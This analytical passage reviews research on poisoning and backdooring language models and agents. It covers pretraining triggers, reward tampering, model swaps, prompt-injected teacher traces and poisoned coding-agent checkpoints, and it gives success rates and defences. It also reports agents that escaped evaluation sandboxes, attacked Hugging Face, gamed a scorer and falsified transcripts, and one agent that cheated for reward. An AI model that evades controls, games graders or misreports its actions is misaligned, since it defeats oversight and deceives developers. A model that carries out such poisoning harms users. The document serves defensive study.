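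The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model. The larger model learned the backdoor just as well, even though it trained on more than twenty times as much clean text.

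Souly and colleagues suggest that more clean data dilutes the poison, but larger models learn from fewer examples, so the two effects offset each other. The attacker probably also benefits because clean text almost never contains the trigger, and so does little to counteract what the model learns from the poison.

A second experiment separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage. The researchers continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters on data in which 0.1% to 5% of the samples were poisoned, this time to make the model switch from English to German. Success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them. Packing many poisoned samples into the same training step made each one less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number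 of separate updates to learn the behaviour. An outsider whose pages end up scattered across a huge dataset gets this spacing without having to arrange it.

Developers keep enlarging their datasets, so an attacker who needs to poison a percentage of the documents has more work with every new generation of models, while one who needs only a fixed number has the same work and more places to put them. Inspection also becomes less useful when the number is fixed and the dataset grows. In a dataset of 250 million documents, someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents. The K2 team found faults in its data by random reading, but those faults were common.

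Dilution may sometimes even help an attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that poisoned examples with little or no effect alone produced a backdoor when clean examples of the same kind were added during fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples connects the odd behaviour with the whole task, but learns that the trigger makes the difference when it also sees the task without the trigger or the behaviour. The clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones, which is rare in pre-training data. The result is still a reason to doubt that adding clean data always makes a model safer.

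### Where the 250-document result stops

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data. It notes that producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and that most attackers would want something more useful, such as insecure code or leaked data. It also notes that the largest model in the experiment was small by current standards, with 13 billion parameters against 375 billion for the largest K2 model. Banerjee and Aarne go further than the evidence when they cite the experiment as suggesting that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size.

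*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a test from October 2026, supports the cautious reading. Researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned the training data with ordinary-looking documents, such as programmers' notes on code changes. These documents stated that the right response to a file path containing a certain string was a command that downloads and runs a program from elsewhere.

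With 250 poisoned documents, the attack had a 0% success rate at all three model sizes, even though the researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a single malicious command as a success. This doesn't quite refute the earlier result. The reported poisoning rates imply documents of only about 200 tokens, so the models saw roughly a ninth as much poisoned text as in the gibberish experiment. The researchers also ran each test only once and measured success after post-training, which may have removed some of the poisoning's effect. Still, the result suggests that the "near-constant number" differs for each behaviour and is well above 250 for harmful actions.

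The attack did work when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives a success rate of 92.7% for the 4-billion-parameter agent, and no malicious commands in response to ordinary requests. It also notes that 92.7% is not the chance of a malicious command in a single run. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, an agent that produced the command in only 8% of its attempts would get about the same score. That rate could still be enough for an attacker, since a popular agent runs millions of times, but 0.1% of a modern dataset is a lot of text to publish and get past the filters.

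### Are larger models easier to poison?

The claim that larger models are more vulnerable can mean two things. Souly and colleagues showed that a larger model needs no more poisoned documents than a smaller one, even though it trains on more clean text. Other researchers have asked whether a larger model learns more from the same mixture of clean and poisoned data.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues gave models of several sizes the same 100 poisoned examples, which taught them to misjudge the tone of texts containing a chosen phrase. The model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as the one with 770 million. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues compared more models, 24 by Banerjee and Aarne's count, and found that larger ones generally picked up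 harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster. In the Gemma-2 family, however, larger versions seemed less susceptible, and Bowen and colleagues thought that studying this family might show how to build models that resist poison better as they get larger.

Both studies poisoned the data for fine-tuning, which a stranger on the web usually can't reach. The evidence from pre-training is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison in only one of their four attacks, and saw no clear pattern in the rest. The agentic experiment did find that larger models were more vulnerable. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) offers one reason why such comparisons disagree. It measured the damage that gibberish and text in the wrong language did to models of four sizes, and found that the damage depended on how far training had progressed as well as on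 size. The model that is damaged more halfway through training may therefore not be the one damaged more at the end.

This evidence doesn't support the old hope that size alone protects a model. It also doesn't establish that the largest commercial models are the most vulnerable, because nobody has published a poisoning experiment on one.

### Does the poison survive post-training?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether post-training overwrites what an outsider planted during pre-training. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then put them through two common forms of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. The attacker knew nothing about the post-training and had to guess how the developer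 would format conversations, so the poisoned documents imitated the chat formats of five other companies' models.

Three of the four attacks survived. A trigger could still make the models produce gibberish, in some cases for every prompt. Another trigger made them repeat private text they had been given, and in models with more than a billion parameters it extracted more of that text than a handwritten prompt designed to do the same. The third attack used no trigger, so it affected anyone who asked. It taught the models to prefer one product to another, or to believe a false comparison such as California being larger than Texas. The gibberish attack survived even when the poison was only 0.001% of the training data. That is a million tokens, within a factor of three of the amount in the 250-document experiment.

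Only the jailbreak attack failed. Its trigger was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests, but after post-training the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. They still behaved oddly when given the trigger, often producing incoherent text, so post-training had not completely erased the poison. Zhang and colleagues thought their models might have been too weak to learn the pattern properly because they were trained on only about 5% of a full training run's data.

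This seemed to conflict with well-known experiments by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors survived safety training. But Hubinger's team inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model on large amounts of malicious data, which someone who posts on the web cannot do. Souly and colleagues report that their pre-training backdoors did not survive post-training either, although they used small models and a simple procedure and don't consider the question settled. When they only continued training on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

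The agentic backdoor is the clearest case of a harmful action surviving post-training. It persisted through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. By contrast, Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed most of the effect of poisoned comments that favoured one of two rival entities. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the comments raised the smallest model's preference for the favoured entity by 18.6 percentage points. After fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained, or about 40%. In models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained.

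Post-training may remove only the poisoned behaviour that its own examples contradict, which would explain most of these results. Safety training mostly teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of what the jailbreak poison taught. It has no examples involving file paths that contain a particular string, so it doesn't train the model out of producing the malicious command. The false beliefs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation less well, because they lasted even though they had no trigger. An attacker would have a better chance with a backdoor aimed at some obscure situation than with one aimed at the model's safety rules.

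### Did public repositories poison DeepSeek R1?

The best-known claim of a real attack involves the kind of behaviour that did not survive in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Banerjee and Aarne write that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, by placing malicious text in public GitHub repositories. They present this as evidence that integrity attacks are already happening. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a February 2025 blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), so one of its two authors is describing their own attack.

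Pliny, who is known for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), had published a GitHub repository of them for more than 25 models. According to the post, users could jailbreak R1 by asking it to research what Pliny's account had written about "liberating" AI models and then liberate itself the same way. The post says this worked without a live internet connection and concludes that DeepSeek must have trained the model on the repository.

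R1 was quite possibly trained on text about Pliny, since the repository and much discussion of it were public. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI systems in a model's pre-training data affects its behaviour even after post-training. But the post's argument depends on a stronger claim, that text from this repository caused the model to drop its safety rules, and the post gives no direct evidence for that. It includes no sample of DeepSeek's training data and no comparison with a model that was not trained on the repository. It treats the prompt's success as proof that the data was compromised, which is the claim in dispute.

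Ordinary prompting could explain the same result. The request names a famous jailbreaker, tells the model to imitate that person's jailbreaks and asks for clear proof that it has done so, which makes the request itself a jailbreak. R1 was also unusually easy to jailbreak. Days before the post appeared, *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) described tests in which DeepSeek's model failed to block a single attempt. Cisco suggested that the company's training methods might have weakened the model's safeguards, though ITPro noted that no direct evidence linked the two. If nearly any jailbreak worked on R1, the success of this one is weak evidence that the training data was poisoned.

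Live search is a less likely explanation, but the post does not rule it out, because the only evidence that search was off is the authors' statement. The prompt begins by asking the model to "research" something, and a chatbot with web access could have found the repository and followed it. That would be an attack on what a deployed system reads, with no change to the model.

Anyone could have tested the poisoning explanation, because R1's weights are public. They could have run the model offline and sent it the prompt many times with Pliny's name, then many times with an invented one. If the model dropped its rules equally often with both names, Pliny's name would have no effect and the poisoning explanation would lose most of its support. If the model dropped them much more often with the real name, the likely cause would be training on text about Pliny, although that text could as easily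 have come from social media or news articles as from the repository.

Even that result would not settle whether this was an attack. Pliny published the jailbreaks for people to use on existing models, and the post does not show that anyone wrote them to corrupt DeepSeek's training. A crawler may have collected them along with everything else on GitHub. In that case, DeepSeek would have had a data problem without an attacker, much like the K2 team's misleading folder names.

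## What does access inside an AI developer add?

People with access to an AI developer's systems may include employees and thieves with an employee's password, and AI agents that the developer runs may have access too. Read access lets them see how the developer chooses, filters and tests its data, while write access lets them change that data, the code that trains on it or the finished model. An engineer may be allowed to read a filter's rules but not edit them. An attacker with only read access still has to introduce poisoned data from outside, but no longer has to guess which data will get past the developer's selection, filtering and tests.

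### What an attacker learns by reading

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much poisoned text an outsider would need to publish to plant a backdoor despite a good filter. They take a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume, from the 250-document result, that about 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough. If the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to publish about 287 million tokens for 287,000 to get through. If it catches 99%, about 29 million are enough. An attacker who has read the filter's rules and can write text that always passes needs only 287,000.

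A filter applies the same rules to every document, so a thousand similar documents will probably all pass or all fail, whereas the calculation assumes that each has its own small chance of passing. An outsider whose text fails gains little by publishing more of it, so reading the rules matters most to attackers who would otherwise get nothing through. Reading them can't make up for documents that pass the filter but don't teach the model the intended behavior. In the experiments with 250 documents, models learned to produce gibberish but not to run a harmful command.

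For an attacker, knowing what other data the developer plans to train on can matter as much as knowing its filters. *Homeopathic Learning* found that the same 5,000 poisoned examples had either no effect or a strong one, depending on the clean examples used alongside them in training. An attacker who has seen the plan can better predict the result.

Knowing the developer's tests helps an attacker hide a backdoor. In a separate essay, Banerjee doubts that the backdoor in the 2028 scenario would stay secret. That backdoor responds to American coding conventions, which are so common that someone would quite plausibly trigger it before release. A backdoor that responds only to an obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it affects only code that contains the phrase. Attackers who have read the tests can look for a trigger between these extremes, such as a fairly common situation that the tests don't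 cover.

### What an attacker can change by writing

An attacker who can edit the filters that screen training data can poison the dataset without altering it directly. Banerjee and Aarne describe replacing a filter with a less accurate one, or corrupting the data the developer uses to build it. Either change lets in more poisoned documents from the public web, and anyone who later reviews the dataset will find that these documents passed every check.

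An attacker with write access to post-training data has more control. They can compose both the question and the model answer, and decide how many such pairs to include.

An attacker with inside access can also change the reward code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a grader gives one point to code that passes its tests, and an attacker changes it to give 1.2 points if the code also uses a certain company's software. The model will gradually learn to favour that software. The tasks are unchanged and contain no examples of this preference, so a filter that checks only the tasks will not detect the attack.

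In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) introduced an attack in which a grader gives poisoned rewards to make a model misaligned, so that it acts against its developer's intentions. They consider internal attackers the most capable because employees, and misaligned models working inside a company, have direct access to the datasets and reward mechanisms.

Attackers can also insert bugs into the training code to slow training down or spoil the result. Banerjee and Aarne consider this quite plausible but exclude it from their report, which focuses on poisoned data.

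### Does post-training poisoning require inside access?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoning post-training data requires insider access because most of that data is private. In a footnote, they make an exception for dishonest thumbs-up ratings. Banerjee's essay makes the same claim without the exception.

This exception is enough to make the claim false as worded. An attacker needs only one data source that is open to outsiders, even if most are private. Hillel and colleagues used such a source in their experiment, in which a single user's votes inserted invented facts into a model. An attacker can sometimes reach private data too, because contractors and paid raters write some of it without entering the developer's network. Banerjee and Aarne themselves recommend extra scrutiny of data from outside firms such as Scale AI.

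The claim is stronger if it is about control. Dishonest raters can reward only answers that the model has already given. They have to wait for the developer to train on their votes, honest users may outvote them, and they can't see whether the developer discarded their votes. Someone who edits the dataset directly has none of these problems. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because developers expect attacks from the internet and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. This is a reasonable guess, but they cite no evidence for it.

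Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the usual historical example of users corrupting a model from outside, is good evidence that strangers can make a public chatbot say terrible things but weaker evidence that they can poison its training. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day of its launch in March 2016, after it had posted racist abuse on Twitter. Some of the worst posts were sentences that users had told Tay to repeat, which a chatbot can do without learning anything, so those posts don't show that the system had changed for the next user.

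Inside access is therefore necessary in fewer cases, namely when the developer takes no data from outsiders at this stage or when the attack requires a larger share of the dataset than outsiders can supply.

### Planting a behaviour in post-training data

Experimenters usually give themselves the control that an insider would have. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of normal behaviour in most contexts and harmful behaviour, such as inserting vulnerabilities into code, whenever a trigger such as a date was present. The resulting backdoors survived safety training. Banerjee, who summarises the work, says its main weakness is that the trigger appears in plain text in the poisoned data, where a filter might catch it.

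In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on another dataset, whose trigger was a visible made-up word. One filter looked for unusually frequent words, and the other used a language model as a judge. Both caught every poisoned example without any information about what the attack was. An insider who uses such data has to rely on nobody checking it or be able to switch off the checks.

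Later methods leave out the visible trigger. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact identified him, but the model took on a broadly harmful Hitler persona. They also trained a model to behave like the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the evil Terminator's goals. They call this an inductive backdoor, because the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from what it learned before fine-tuning.

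Banerjee and Aarne are probably too pessimistic when they say they know of no technique that detects inductive backdoors. When Draganov and colleagues told a judge model what the attack was, it removed every poisoned example from the Hitler dataset and from a second dataset by Betley's team, about Israeli dishes. It removed fewer than one in a thousand clean examples. But a real defender wouldn't be told what the attack was, and so wouldn't know to look for Hitler.

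Draganov and colleagues designed their attack to work even against a defender who knows the target. They instructed a "teacher" model to answer briefly and to feel positively about something, such as the United Kingdom, and had it respond to tens of thousands of ordinary requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers appeared to teach only brevity. For example, the teacher explained what an API is with "A software intermediary." Other models trained on these answers still came to favour the target.

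To measure the effect, the researchers asked each trained model, in 50 different wordings, to name its favourite thing of the relevant kind. Models trained on brief answers from a neutral teacher almost never named the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named it after training on poisoned data from a different company's model, Gemma-3, and how much two defences helped.

| Target | A random tenth of the data removed, as a control | Filtered by a judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
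|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge was given the target, the method and examples to compare, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, about the same rate at which the filters flagged clean ones. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from both defences as marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing. Paraphrasing cut the figure for Stalin by three quarters, and in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini it cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24%.

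They also trained a classifier on actual poisoned examples for the same four targets, an advantage no real defender would have. In GPT-4.1 Mini, this eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the model still named the other three targets in 34% to 56% of its answers.

The attack works only when a large share of the dataset is poisoned. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, and when the researchers diluted the data for one model, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. In the 250-document result, by contrast, success depended only on the number of poisoned documents. The attack therefore suits an employee or supplier who provides a whole dataset, and is of little use to someone who can contribute one example in a thousand.

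The effect is also hard to predict. After training on data from the same teacher, Qwen3-14B named Reagan as its favourite president 96% of the time, while Gemma-4-12B did so only 6% of the time. An attacker would probably have to test the poison on the target model or a close copy, which again favours insiders. The experiment shows that a harmless preference can pass through data that looks clean, but not that a plan to sabotage software could.

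Checking the finished model worked better than checking the data, at least for the simple version of the attack. When the researchers asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, a judge model flagged a problem every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective against a backdoored version, in which a mention of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) likewise reports that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

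### When clean data completes the backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* gives developers a reason not to trust the result if they test a suspect batch of data by training a small model on that batch alone. In its experiment, a model instructed to respond in German continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and the lists contained no German words. A copy of the model that trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German.

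The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The new copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training was not the cause. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

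This fits the paper's explanation that a model needs clean examples to tell the trigger from the task. A model that has seen only poisoned lists associates the German with the task of continuing a list. The German never appears in ordinary conversation because that task isn't part of it.

A simple regression model in the paper expresses this as a formula for L, the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

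L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the theory isn't confirmed just because 0.76 is close to the observed 72%. The formula also doesn't explain why one of the models learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

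Another experiment used examples of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by gaming the grader. Each example included an explicit instruction to care only about the score. Developers use such instructions to keep the habit from spreading to other situations. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when it later saw the instruction, compared with 4.3% for a model without this training. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. The effect is much smaller than with the German lists, but it is more worrying because the model learned general misbehaviour from examples that contained only a narrow kind of cheating.

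These results come from two small language models and an image classifier, and the researchers didn't test pre-training. Within those limits, they show that an insider might need to add little poisoned data. About 500 poisoned lists were enough for the German backdoor alongside 100,000 clean ones, and a developer might unknowingly supply similar clean data.

Clean data weakened the simple form of Phantom Transfer but strengthened this attack, probably because the trigger, a name, sets the poisoned examples apart. Clean examples can then teach the model when to behave differently instead of contradicting the poisoned ones. When the researchers removed the names from the German experiment, the effect disappeared.

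### Changing the weights or replacing the model

Someone with write access to a saved model can change its weights directly, without tampering with any data. Banerjee and Aarne consider two crude ways to damage the weights: setting some to zero and adding random noise. Both are fairly easy to spot. The zeros are visible in the file, and noise raises the model's error in predicting text, called the "loss", which developers record whenever they save a copy during training. If the loss falls slowly from 2.10 to 2.07 and then jumps to 2.60 in the next copy, an engineer can see roughly when the damage happened and go back to an earlier copy.

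Banerjee adds that developers may have the information to detect an attack but not look for one, and suspects that those in a hurry skip these checks. Some sabotage might also reduce a model's performance in real work without lowering its benchmark scores.

The argument applies only to changes that make the whole model worse, as both examples do. An attacker could take a saved copy of the model, train it a little further on poisoned examples and put it back with its general performance almost unchanged, so the loss record would look normal.

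This is close to what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the real one. They worry about it more than crude damage. The substitute can behave normally in routine tests. A swap also "sidesteps every data-level defense entirely", in Banerjee's words, because the poison was never in the developer's training data, so an investigation of that data will find nothing.

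A swapped model is hard to notice from its behaviour, but a developer that has kept a trusted fingerprint of the approved model can easily prove the swap by comparing the two. Signed model files exist for this purpose. The comparison works best on a finished model, because the weights change at every step of training and there is no fixed version to compare against. An insider who can also change the record of approved fingerprints could defeat the check at any stage.

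Convincingly swapping a model for an altered version probably takes more access than poisoning does. The attacker needs the real model, or something very like it, to start from, and then needs permission to deploy the altered version. The first step breaches confidentiality and the second breaches integrity, so protecting the weights from theft also makes this attack harder.

### The ByteDance intern

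One public case of an insider interfering with training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It dismissed an intern in August 2024, and the story spread that October. According to a message in several WeChat groups, reported by TechNode (2024), an intern had inserted destructive code into a leading company's training of a large model to make the results unreliable. According to the same message, the sabotage affected more than 8,000 GPUs (the processors that train models) and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. The South China Morning Post reported social media posts saying that the intern was motivated by dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated.

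ByteDance confirmed, in a statement translated by Futurism, that the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. It denied that this had affected its commercial projects, online business or large models, and said that the intern had never worked in its AI Lab. Fortune (2024) reports that the company called the claims about GPUs and losses "seriously exaggerated".

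In both versions, a company insider deliberately disrupted model training. The versions differ on the scale of the disruption and which models were involved. The claims about the motive and the destructive code come from anonymous posts, and the reassurances come from the company, which has a reason to play down the damage.

Neither version suggests that the intern hid a behaviour in a model, so this was sabotage and provides little evidence about how feasible a backdoor is. If the posts describe the code accurately, the attack was also of a kind that Banerjee and Aarne exclude from their scope, and checking the training data would not have revealed it.

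### AI agents with inside access

Banerjee and Aarne define insiders as employees and treat misaligned AI agents as a separate threat, but they assume both have the same direct access to a developer's training systems and data. AI companies use models to write code and want them to automate research, which could give a model the chance to tamper with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne thought existing models probably lacked the ability to do this. The events of July 2026 at OpenAI suggest that models now have at least the necessary break-in skills.

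According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents began as insiders with legitimate access to a store of software packages, then became intruders by exploiting flaws to go further.

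OpenAI's account reports no altered training data or weights. The agents mostly tried to read information about how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had found their answers, and many kept attacking for days even though they already had answers it would have accepted.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had corrupted about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, leaving false accounts of some of the agents' actions, always on a small scale. A developer that used such transcripts as training data would be training its next model on false records.

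OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during an earlier training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced this behavior. In one case, an agent assigned to recreate a software package broke through its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. The agent briefly questioned whether this was allowed but carried on. It could affect training without access to the reward code, because every successful cheat became an example for the model to learn from.

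## How can a break-in at a supplier corrupt a model?

A developer can keep intruders and dishonest employees out of its training systems and still get a corrupted model, because much of what goes into the model comes from elsewhere. In *Poison in the Well*, Lohn (2021) divides these outside resources into datasets, pretrained models and software libraries. For example, engineers on Google's translation service used machine learning to replace 500,000 lines of code with 500, but those 500 lines relied on a library of 2.5 million lines. Lohn considers it virtually impossible for a developer to work out who has shaped every component.

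Suppose a hospital builds an assistant on a model from a public hub. The model's publisher trained it on a dataset from another company, which paid a contractor to label the examples. An intruder who changes the labels at the contractor corrupts the dataset, then the published model and finally the hospital's assistant. The hospital could search its own network and find no break-in, because it received the publisher's genuine file and the publisher didn't know that anything was wrong.

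What an intruder can do depends on the supplier. At a dataset host or a model hub, an intruder with the password to a single publishing account may be able to replace the files that later visitors download. At a labelling contractor, an intruder with one rater's password can falsify that rater's answers, while one with access to the contractor's database could corrupt a whole delivery. The difference matters for attacks such as Phantom Transfer, which work only when a large share of a dataset is poisoned. Software packages pose an added danger because they run on the developer's own computers. A malicious package can edit training data there or steal passwords, so a break-in at the package's publisher can lead to a break-in at the developer.

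Only some attacks through suppliers begin with a break-in. Lohn writes that in 2018 an attacker stole the password of the developer of SSH Decorator, a library for secure connections, and made the library send out its users' secret keys. Another library, Event-Stream, was corrupted without a break-in. The volunteer who maintained it grew tired of the work and handed it to a second volunteer, who promptly altered the code to steal Bitcoin.

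### Three ways to poison an agent's training

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested what attackers could do at three points in the supply chain for AI agents. Developers often train an agent on traces, which record what another agent saw and did at each step of a task. They can get traces from outside vendors, pay people to produce them, or have a strong "teacher" model work through tasks and then train a cheaper "student" model on the results.

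In most of the experiments, the attacker wanted the student to send a user's private information to the attacker's server whenever the student read something containing a trigger. The researchers used two standard tests. In τ-Bench, the agent handles customer service requests using software tools, and the trigger was an official-looking privacy notice in a customer's record. In WebArena, the agent carries out tasks on websites, and the trigger was a page element that the agent could read but human visitors could not see.

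| Entry point | What the attacker controls | Does the attacker have to break in? | How often the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Some of the traces the developer trains on | Not to supply their own traces, but usually to alter another supplier's | 97% on τ-Bench with 2.5% of the data poisoned, and 99% on WebArena with 1% |
| Pre-trained model | The model the developer starts from | Not to publish their own model, but usually to replace someone else's | Over 90% on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena, after further training on clean data |
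| Environment | A web page or tool the teacher uses while producing traces | Not to use their own page or tool, but usually to alter someone else's | 100% on τ-Bench with 5% of the data poisoned, and 92% on WebArena with 2.3% |

The fine-tuning data combined poisoned traces with about 4,000 clean ones for τ-Bench and 45,000 for WebArena. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 80 produced the leak in about 1% of tasks, but 100 produced it in 97%. On WebArena, the attack needed at least 225 to work at all. These counts are similar to the 250 documents that were enough to make a model write gibberish, but the datasets here are much smaller, so an attacker has to supply between about 0.5% and 2.5% of the data. A company that sells traces could do that easily, but it would be much harder for a stranger.

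Larger models were no more resistant to the attack. With 5% of the τ-Bench data poisoned, it succeeded 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The wording of the trigger made a big difference. On WebArena at the same poisoning rate, a natural-language trigger worked 98% of the time, compared with only 8% for a string of random-looking identifiers.

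A developer who screens the traces before training may still miss the poisoned ones. Boisvert and colleagues tried four guardrail models, which other groups had trained to flag harmful text, and none caught more than 8% of the poisoned traces. The one that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean τ-Bench data, because customer service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers. Poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones, so the finished agents' scores didn't reveal the poisoning either.

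To test the second entry point, the researchers acted as a developer who downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on clean data. On WebArena, they fine-tuned it on the original poisoned dataset with the poisoned samples removed, and the backdoor still worked every time. The τ-Bench version is a less convincing test of whether clean data helps, because only 70 of the up to 5,000 clean examples came from the airline tasks in the test. The rest were general examples of tool use.

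Reinforcement learning didn't remove a backdoor either. Three rounds of training on 200 clean tasks raised a poisoned agent's task success rate from 35% to 45%, but the attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time. This fits the idea that post-training removes only the behaviour that its examples contradict. The trigger never appeared in the clean tasks, and the reward depended only on finishing the task, which an agent can do while also leaking data. A detector that looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity caught every attack, but it raised false alarms on 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena tasks, too many for practical use.

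### From a web page to post-training data

The third entry point, the environment, is the new one. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or a tool's output, and the teacher model reads it while collecting traces. If the teacher follows the instruction, the trace records the leak as part of a successful task. In the WebArena experiment, one model then described what each trace had accomplished, another scored the trace, and only high-scoring traces went into the training data. Of the resulting 54,000 samples, 1,242 were poisoned. The student model learned the teacher's leaking behavior from these samples.

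This is another exception to Banerjee and Aarne's claim that poisoning post-training data requires inside access. The attacker only needs to control a page or tool that the teacher model will use, and never touches the developer's dataset. Developers train on records of this kind of use, as the K2 team did.

However, Boisvert and colleagues inserted the instruction into the pages and tools of their test environments, so they didn't measure how likely a real teacher would be to visit an attacker's website. An attacker could improve the odds by running many websites or by breaking into one the teacher was sure to visit. The attack therefore doesn't require an intrusion, but an intrusion could solve the attacker's main problem of getting the teacher to see the instruction.

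There is also some doubt about what the student learned. The experiment used the hidden instruction itself as the trigger, so at test time the student was reading a direct request to leak data. It already obeyed that request 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena before fine-tuning, which raised those rates to 100% and 92%. The increase is large, but it is closer to making an agent more likely to fall for one particular trick than to giving it a secret behaviour that nobody could guess.

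Because the instruction stays in the trace, it is also easier to find. One guardrail model caught 69% of the poisoned web traces without flagging any clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues argue that more than 370 poisoned traces would remain, above the 225 at which direct poisoning began to work. But that was the threshold for any success at all, and they did not train a model on the filtered data. Their argument is stronger on τ-Bench, where the best detector caught only 21%. That would leave 158 poisoned traces, and 100 had been enough for a reliable attack with the fine-tuning data.

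### Poisoned models behind coding agents

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft researchers published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a warning about the same kind of supply chain. It discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Three of its five named authors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detailed experiment with poisoned checkpoints.

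The attacker in that experiment fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result as a good coding model for people to download, which requires no intrusion. An intruder who took over a respected publisher's account could release the same file under a name that users already trust, and would probably reach more victims.

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its commands. Suppose a user asks the agent to find unfinished notes in a project, and one of the files contains the trigger. The model issues both the search and the attacker's command, and the harness runs them, but the final reply mentions only the notes. Syros and colleagues tried three such commands. One deleted the user's project, one sent the attacker every command the user later typed, and one let the attacker connect to the computer.

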